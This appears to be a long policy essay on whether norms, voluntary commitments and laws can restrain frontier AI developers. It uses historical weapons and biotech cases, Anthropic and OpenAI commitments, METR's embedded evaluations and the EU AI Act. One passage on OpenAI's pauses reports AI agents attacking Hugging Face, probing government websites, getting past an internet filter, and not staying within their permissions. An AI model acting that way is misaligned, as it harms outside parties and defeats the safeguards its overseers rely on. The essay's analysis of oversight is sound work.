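The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo helps to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation, but it doesn't fully account for US restraint. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949, and it later fought opponents without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, accepting defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon.

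Some of the best evidence for the taboo on atomic weapons comes from officials who disliked it, because they had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo.

Defenders of the deterrence explanation reply that North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949 and China from 1964, so attacking North Korea or North Vietnam risked a wider war. The United States also had military reasons for restraint. Guerrillas in a jungle were poor nuclear targets, and in 1991 it could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. Between states that can destroy each other, deterrence alone may be enough to explain restraint, so their restraint is weak evidence that norms work.

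Every nuclear power, of which there are nine today, has complied with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, though most had other reasons to. The taboo probably gave governments another reason not to use them in wars where retaliation was unlikely, but there is no clear case in which it was the only reason.

Nobody has broken the norm against using nuclear weapons, so the consequences of breaking it can only be predicted. NSC 68, an influential American policy document from 1950, predicted that the American public would support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that there would be more disapproval abroad, particularly in Western Europe (Schwartz, 2024). That disapproval would have mattered because the United States needed allies. But foreign disapproval may be weaker than NSC 68 predicted. In survey experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, respondents were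 no less supportive of a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country than of one by their own. Support ranged from 37% to 54%, although none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

### Testing the taboo

If nuclear use were taboo, people would reject it even when it had practical advantages. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that Al Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and gave different groups different odds of success. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work as the conventional one. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their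 military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, adapted the choice President Truman faced in 1945 to an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. Respondents could choose to continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, which relies on a newspaper column by the researchers, puts the sample at 620 people.

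*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians, to the invasion. In a separate group, 67% preferred a conventional air strike that would kill the same number to the invasion. Making the strike nuclear therefore reduced support by 11 percentage points, which is a rough measure of the taboo's strength in this experiment. In another version, the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians, and 60% said they would approve of it, according to Stanford News (2017).

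Opinion about Hiroshima itself had meanwhile moved the other way. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that support for Truman's decision fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015. Americans had come to disapprove of the bombing in retrospect, but many would repeat it if they faced the same choice. A UMass Amherst survey found similar disapproval. When asked in general terms, 83% of respondents said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. People support an absolute ban more readily before anyone has explained what they would give up by keeping it.

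Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the fictitious scenarios in these experiments leave out real political stakes. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments since 2019 with versions of the Iran scenario, finds that preferences depend heavily on context and on the individual. Presidents decide whether to launch, and later studies found significant gaps between elite and public attitudes. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a president would do. They are better evidence against relying on voters to stop a president from launching, which is also the lesson Preble (2017) drew from them in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

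For AI developers who say they want to slow down, the worrying result is how quickly support for restraint fell as its price rose.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto.

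The United States had practical reasons to comply. It already had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological weapons would add much. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped weaker countries more than the United States. Most other members had never wanted biological weapons, so they had almost nothing to give up by complying.

The Soviet Union reached the opposite conclusion and in the early 1970s set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people to develop anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected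 in 1989, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

By then the Soviet Union, which had broken the treaty, no longer existed either. It had faced suspicion and American accusations over the breach, but no serious penalty. The Soviet government went to great lengths to hide the programme, which shows that it recognised the norm, but the norm did not give it enough reason to stop.

In the inequality from the first section, *r* stands for what a developer or state would lose through conscience and reputation. A secret breach damages a reputation only if it is discovered. Suppose there is no fine, the loss from guilt is 1, the loss of reputation from exposure is 10, and the gain from cheating is 5. If the chance of exposure is 10%, *r* is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and cheating is worthwhile. If the chance is 90%, *r* is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and cheating is not worthwhile. So verification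 can make a norm effective without any power to punish. Without verification, a norm relies almost entirely on conscience, and governments that run secret weapons programmes are unlikely to feel much guilt.

### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

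The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier experiments needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biomedical research, turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

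The scientists gave up very little, since the pause lasted months and applied to a short list of experiments while most of biology carried on. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators away. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to benefit, because scientists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it.

Once funding depended on following the rules, scientists could be punished for breaking them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost his post as head of department and some of his research grants. By then, experience had persuaded most biologists that the dangers were smaller than they had first feared, and the rules were becoming looser. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on a short pause,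 but weaker evidence that they would keep to a long one, or to one that cost them a lot of money.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year.

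The norm against starting a pregnancy with edited embryos was clear. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers had called it irresponsible until there was better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also prohibited it, but specified no serious penalty. Almost every other scientist who could have done it held back. They had professional reputations to protect, many worked in countries where it was illegal, and there were safer ways to prevent a baby from catching HIV.

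He seems to have expected fame, and possibly national honour, for being first. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, and some objected privately, but none stopped him or alerted the public. The norm was strong, but nobody thought it was their job to enforce it.

He Jiankui was punished only after the gene-edited babies were born. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. No rush of imitators followed, but the outrage and the prison sentence came so close together that we can't tell how much each contributed to the later restraint. Before the births, the norm against implanting edited embryos had little enforcement behind it, and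 one ambitious person was able to break it.

### Grace's case for slowing down without a treaty

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, uses several of these cases to argue that people give up on restraint too easily. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have also left human cloning alone without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

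She concludes from this that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people assume. Restraint can spread without a treaty. People may separately decide that something is a bad idea, as they do about eating sand, or avoid it because it is "not done", like wearing Victorian clothes in the street. Countries with similar worries may also pass similar laws without coordinating. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

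But many of her examples depend on enforcement. A regulator blocked the strep A trials, and a court imprisoned He Jiankui. By the removal test, these cases show that a slowdown can happen without a treaty, but not that it can happen without law. This fits her argument, since she counts local regulation among the ways that attitudes take effect, but it gives less support to the hope that AI developers will restrain themselves.

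She also argues that AI need not be an arms race. In one of her games, two players decide whether to build a powerful AI at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a probability *d* that both lose 10 in a catastrophe instead. Building alone is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* − 1, or 9 − 20*d*, on average, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is below 45%. If the other player builds, not building loses 10 for certain, while building loses 1 + 10*d* on average, so building is better if *d* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt.

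Grace uses 50% in her example, but she reports that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of extinction at 5–10%, which would make this game an arms race. She warns that her figures are invented, and a larger loss from catastrophe would lower both thresholds. In another of her models, the chance of doom is only 7% and the rival is racing at full speed, yet going slowly is still best because half of one's safety work also protects the rival. The results depend so much on the assumptions that they undermine confident claims that racing is rational, though they don't establish that restraint is rational either.

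One reply to Grace is that restraint would slow the careful developers and let the reckless ones win. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about AI takeover, who expected that if the two most cautious companies backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. He also expected the number of capable developers to grow as chips and knowledge spread. Grace answers that even a year or two is valuable, because safety research continues and public opinion can change quickly. Her better answer is that countries with very different cultures have ended up with similar limits on several technologies, so it's wrong to assume a rival will always rush ahead.

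Another reply is that a technology is easier to slow before economies depend on it. Societies found it easier to slow genetically modified crops and new nuclear plants than fossil fuels, because whole economies already ran on fossil fuels. In 2022, powerful general-purpose AI looked more like the crops than fossil fuels. Since then, planned share sales and investments like Alibaba's have considerably strengthened the forces that Grace called feeble.

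Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI when the post appeared, objected that many of Grace's arguments defend AI policy in general rather than slowing down specifically. He would define slowing down AI as reducing the rate at which its capabilities improve. The distinction matters for norms because developers may readily accept a norm against careless release while rejecting any limit on how fast they improve their models.

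### The conditions under which norms held

The four cases suggest that a norm works best when there are few actors, they gain little by breaking it, others can see a breach, and everyone agrees on what it forbids.

| Case | Actors | Visibility of a breach | Gain from a breach | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use | Nine states today | Unmistakable | Often small, given the risk of retaliation and other weapons | Clear: no use at all |
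| Biological weapons | Any state with a modern drug industry | Easy to hide for years | Large, in Soviet eyes | Blurred: defensive research looks much like offensive research |
| Asilomar moratorium | A small community of laboratories | Visible on publication | A few months' lead | Clear: a short list of experiments |
| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Visible once the scientist claims credit | Fame | Clear: no pregnancies |
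| Frontier AI | A handful of developers, possibly more later | Releases are visible, but training and internal use are mostly hidden | Possibly enormous | No agreed line |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and most differ in several ways at once. The biological and nuclear cases are still useful to compare because both involve the Soviet Union. It broke the norm against biological weapons, which it could do in secret, but kept the norm against using nuclear weapons, since any use would have been public and risked nuclear retaliation.

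A norm is easier to keep when it sets a clear line, because there is less to argue about. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule for two enemies to keep, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much and where. Frontier AI still lacks a rule as clear as "no gas", since neither Pachocki's common limits nor the proposed bans on superintelligence have an agreed line.

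Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the four conditions, the small number of actors, and Yudkowsky objects that this may not last. Of the other three, the gain from breaking the norm is the hardest to change by persuasion, unless developers come to believe that winning the race would be a disaster for them too. Visibility is easier to improve, which is a good reason to take embedded evaluators seriously even though they cannot impose fines.

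The cases also differ in how much harm a single failure can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the norm recovered, but a norm against building a catastrophic AI might not recover after one violation.

Norms are therefore more promising for some parts of AI development than for others. A norm that developers publish a risk assessment with each new model is fairly clear, and everyone can see whether the document exists. Publishing it is also a small burden. A norm against using a new model to build its successor too quickly is much more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because the work happens inside the company and cheating could bring a decisive lead.

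## Have AI developers kept promises that nobody could enforce?

AI developers have mostly kept promises that required little of them and were easy for outsiders to see, such as describing what their models can do. Their record on more demanding promises is worse, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept one. Anthropic has twice weakened its safety policy. But in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work when no law required them to.

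### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label content made by AI, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House created no penalty for breaking these promises and no way to monitor them.

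Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

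The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Every company had described its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The second-weakest was rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34%.

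A company that scored zero hasn't necessarily broken its promise. It may guard its weights well but not disclose how, since a description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

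Other scores are generous. Companies that made no audio or images received credit for labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The commitment mentions only "protecting children", so almost any constructive step would satisfy it.

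It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Peer pressure inside the association could explain the gap, but companies with better habits may also have been more likely to join. There was a similar gap between the companies that signed in July 2023 and those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments covered.

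They recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. If a company then said nothing, everyone could see that it had broken a promise. At present, nobody can tell whether a silent company has neglected its commitment or just hasn't reported on it.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

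Four more companies signed later. In 2025 the testing organisation METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

Counting documents tests only the easier part of the promise. The harder part is giving up a model, and outsiders can't tell whether a company would do that until one of its models crosses a threshold. Each company also sets its own thresholds and can change them before a model crosses one.

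### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards at each level. In the original version, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because the model might have been able to help novices build biological weapons.

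By then Anthropic had dropped the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force lacked the tests that would warn of a model approaching level 4, which were part of what Anthropic had said it would define. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Its main list of revisions didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the page did.

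The February 2026 change was more important. Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A six-month pause would leave a company with an eight-month lead still in front, but would put a company with a two-month lead four months behind. The new policy therefore retains the promise only where *g*, the gain from breaking it, is small.

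The obvious explanation for the change is commercial interest, though a company that cared only about safety could have made it too. If its rivals would carry on regardless, pausing alone might give them the lead without making anyone safer. A hunter in the stag hunt who expects the other to leave is in the same position. But Anthropic had made the promise without this condition, and added it when competition was close. The new version also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for companies without a lead.

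In the same revision, Anthropic made a new promise that is much easier to check: to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It kept that promise with its February report, but the promise did not guarantee the report's quality. METR (2026) reviewed the part on AI research and development and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

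### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's restraint followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then paused training and much other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. About a week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

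Other motives may have contributed. Altman had agreed with Amodei's call to slow down a week before the September incident, and he may have felt bound by it. But OpenAI's first pause came in August, before Amodei's essay, so the norm can't explain that pause. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which gave OpenAI a reason to worry about legislators. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, since few businesses would pay for a model that exceeds its instructions.

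An accident can affect every term in *r* + *pF* ≥ *g*. Employees and customers become less forgiving, which raises *r*. Officials start to pay attention, which raises *p*. The gain from carrying on, *g*, also shrinks if the next accident could be worse. An accident therefore gives a company a strong motive for restraint, but too late to prevent the first one. This motive works best when somebody outside the company finds out. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The September incident had no outside victim to disclose it, and the public knows of it because OpenAI chose to report it.

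OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave outsiders no say in when that would be.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no accident had prompted the delay. It is at least six weeks long, and he said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

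The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, its products arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed on 9 November.

The best reply comes from the newsletter itself. On 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus that mentioned delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, which is the newsletter's reason for believing that Anthropic did postpone something. A law written to protect investors thus makes a voluntary promise about AI more believable. But the law only penalises false statements,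 so Anthropic would break no law by starting in December if it had not misled its shareholders.

The prospectus also makes Anthropic's motive harder to judge. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, which suggests a real sacrifice. But any company wants to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product, whatever it thinks about the dangers of AI. Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, since the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that they liked the delay, though, because the stock was joining an index and index funds had to buy it that day.

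The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had also finished training three newer, unreleased models between July and October. A company with unreleased models can postpone its next training run and still have new models to sell for a while, though the generation after those will be delayed.

Amodei's best evidence of a sacrifice is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He wrote that October that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Customers and rivals could at least see when the model came out.

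The 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next is harder to verify than the delay, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. For example, using the new model to make training more stable might make the next model safer, more capable or both, so an engineer in a hurry could call it safety work in good faith. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem, because defensive research is hard to separate from offensive research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model.

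### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that steps like these will spread to other companies. In November he described how recruits can carry a practice from one company to another, and he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He says the "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

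Some practices have spread in this way. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading developers wrote their own. OpenAI matched the commitment to embedded evaluators within days. But companies can copy a practice without copying the parts that would set them back. Twelve companies have frameworks, and probably few of them would give up a lead to follow one. Developers can also copy each other in dropping promises, because a developer with a strict promise to pause gets less credit for it, and looks more exposed, once the best-known example is gone.

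The main objection to the race to the top is that it speeds up AI development. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over its rivals, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards good practice, and drawing its rivals into both. Whether the second justifies the first depends on how good the practices are. thezvi considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he sees very little benefit from the extra speed.

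Amodei replies that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, since it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is evidence that the company is sincere, but it doesn't show how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The disagreement depends on that, and nobody has measured it.

Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. thezvi uses this concession well, arguing that if Anthropic could spread most of its practices from second place, it would have to show that the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed. Amodei does not try to show this in his essay.

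### What embedded evaluators have done so far

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

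Anthropic had softened its position by the time it announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can then object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

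Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also admits that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

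A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a developer or depend on it financially. A consulting firm that is building a business alongside Anthropic will find this standard harder to meet than METR will. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models, and Anthropic itself chose METR to work there.

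### METR's review of Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination of a developer so far began before these arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this project is separate from the embedded evaluators, but it is the best available guide to what outsiders can achieve with deep access.

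METR saw test scores for unreleased models, computing-power figures and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This was a judgement, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

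METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of it came from the use of AI. In informal polls, staff with the newest internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The index may also exaggerate real progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to check.

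Anthropic had not promised to go at any particular speed, so the result does not show a broken promise, but it does show that the six-week delay is small compared with the speedup. At twice the old pace, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, or 52 weeks more than it would have made before. Stopping all progress for six weeks would lose 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, less than a quarter of that gain. The delay sets Anthropic back less than that, because it postpones one training run while other research continues.

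The public cannot check most of this. In the autumn review, Anthropic exercised its right to remove non-public information, cutting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material, but it acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Removals were less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

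McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in the statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial secrets to protect. The argument is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and readers of the public version cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

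### Whether access makes a promise checkable

METR's review did catch one misleading statement. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report understated how much the company was accelerating, which nobody could have established without access to the internal material.

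It was harder to say whether Anthropic had reached a limit in its own policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, read the review alongside the scaling policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic thought it stood. An evaluator can publicly contradict Anthropic's view, but the company still decides what its policy means and what to do about it.

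A narrow promise would be easier to check than a threshold like this one. If METR's team can see when the next pretraining run begins, it could confirm that the run did not start before January without revealing a trade secret. Checking the 14-day wait would require a record of every job that used the new model, and someone independent to decide which jobs counted as safety research. Anthropic has announced neither. thezvi also doubts that developers are providing everything that employee-like access implies, because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive and annoying.

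No law would stop Anthropic from sending METR's team home before the team found something embarrassing. But everyone would notice that the team had left, while nobody outside the company would know if a 14-day wait ended after ten days.

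## Can national law restrain a developer that would rather not comply?

National law can restrain an unwilling developer if regulators can detect a breach and stop the model involved. The laws in force in 2026 are weak in both respects. American states rely on small fines. The European Union can take a model off its market, but by late November it had used its powers over frontier developers only to ask questions.

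### Why detection matters more than punishment

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice people make by weighing what they might gain against what they might lose. The expected penalty is *pF*, as in the first section, so for someone indifferent to risk, doubling *p* deters as much as doubling *F*. Inspectors cost money, while writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing, so a government could apparently save money by employing few inspectors and threatening enormous fines.

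Evidence about real offenders, however, suggests that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. This is the main finding of the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, as summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). In *Deterrence*, Nagin argues more specifically that the certainty of arrest is what deters, regardless of how severe the consequences are.

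One possible reason is that people care less about punishment in the distant future. Durlauf and Nagin compare policies that trade certainty against length while keeping the expected sentence the same. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of one year. Suppose an offender gives each year of a sentence 80% of the weight of the year before. Ten years then feel like 4.5 and two years feel like 1.8. Multiplied by their probabilities, these come to 0.45 and 0.9, so the shorter, likelier sentence deters twice as much.

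Most of this research is about individuals, and companies are easier to deter in some ways and harder in others. A company has lawyers who read the penalty clause and accountants who plan years ahead, so the size of a fine should matter more to it than to an individual offender. But nobody can imprison a company, it cannot pay more than it owns, and the manager who took the risk may have left before the company is fined. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 review of research on corporate crime found the clearest effects where authorities combined several methods, and suggested that consistent inspections help.

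Large penalties did not deter Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, presumably because the cheating looked safe for years. Its cars carried software that recognised the official test and ran the engine cleanly only while the test lasted. Independent researchers measured the emissions on the road, and the resulting scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

An AI regulator knows where every large developer is but may not know when one has broken the law. This is the opposite of a typical burglary, where the police know that a crime has happened but not who did it.

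### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but Soares (2026) notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate, order changes or fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

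The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists giving misleading information and refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine. A developer can therefore be fined for refusing access even if the AI Office never proves any other violation.

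California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of framework that companies used to write voluntarily, but the company still writes it. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can weaken it, as Anthropic weakened its pause promise in February, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

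New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to California's from January 2027 and gives developers less time to report an incident. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
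| EU AI Act | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
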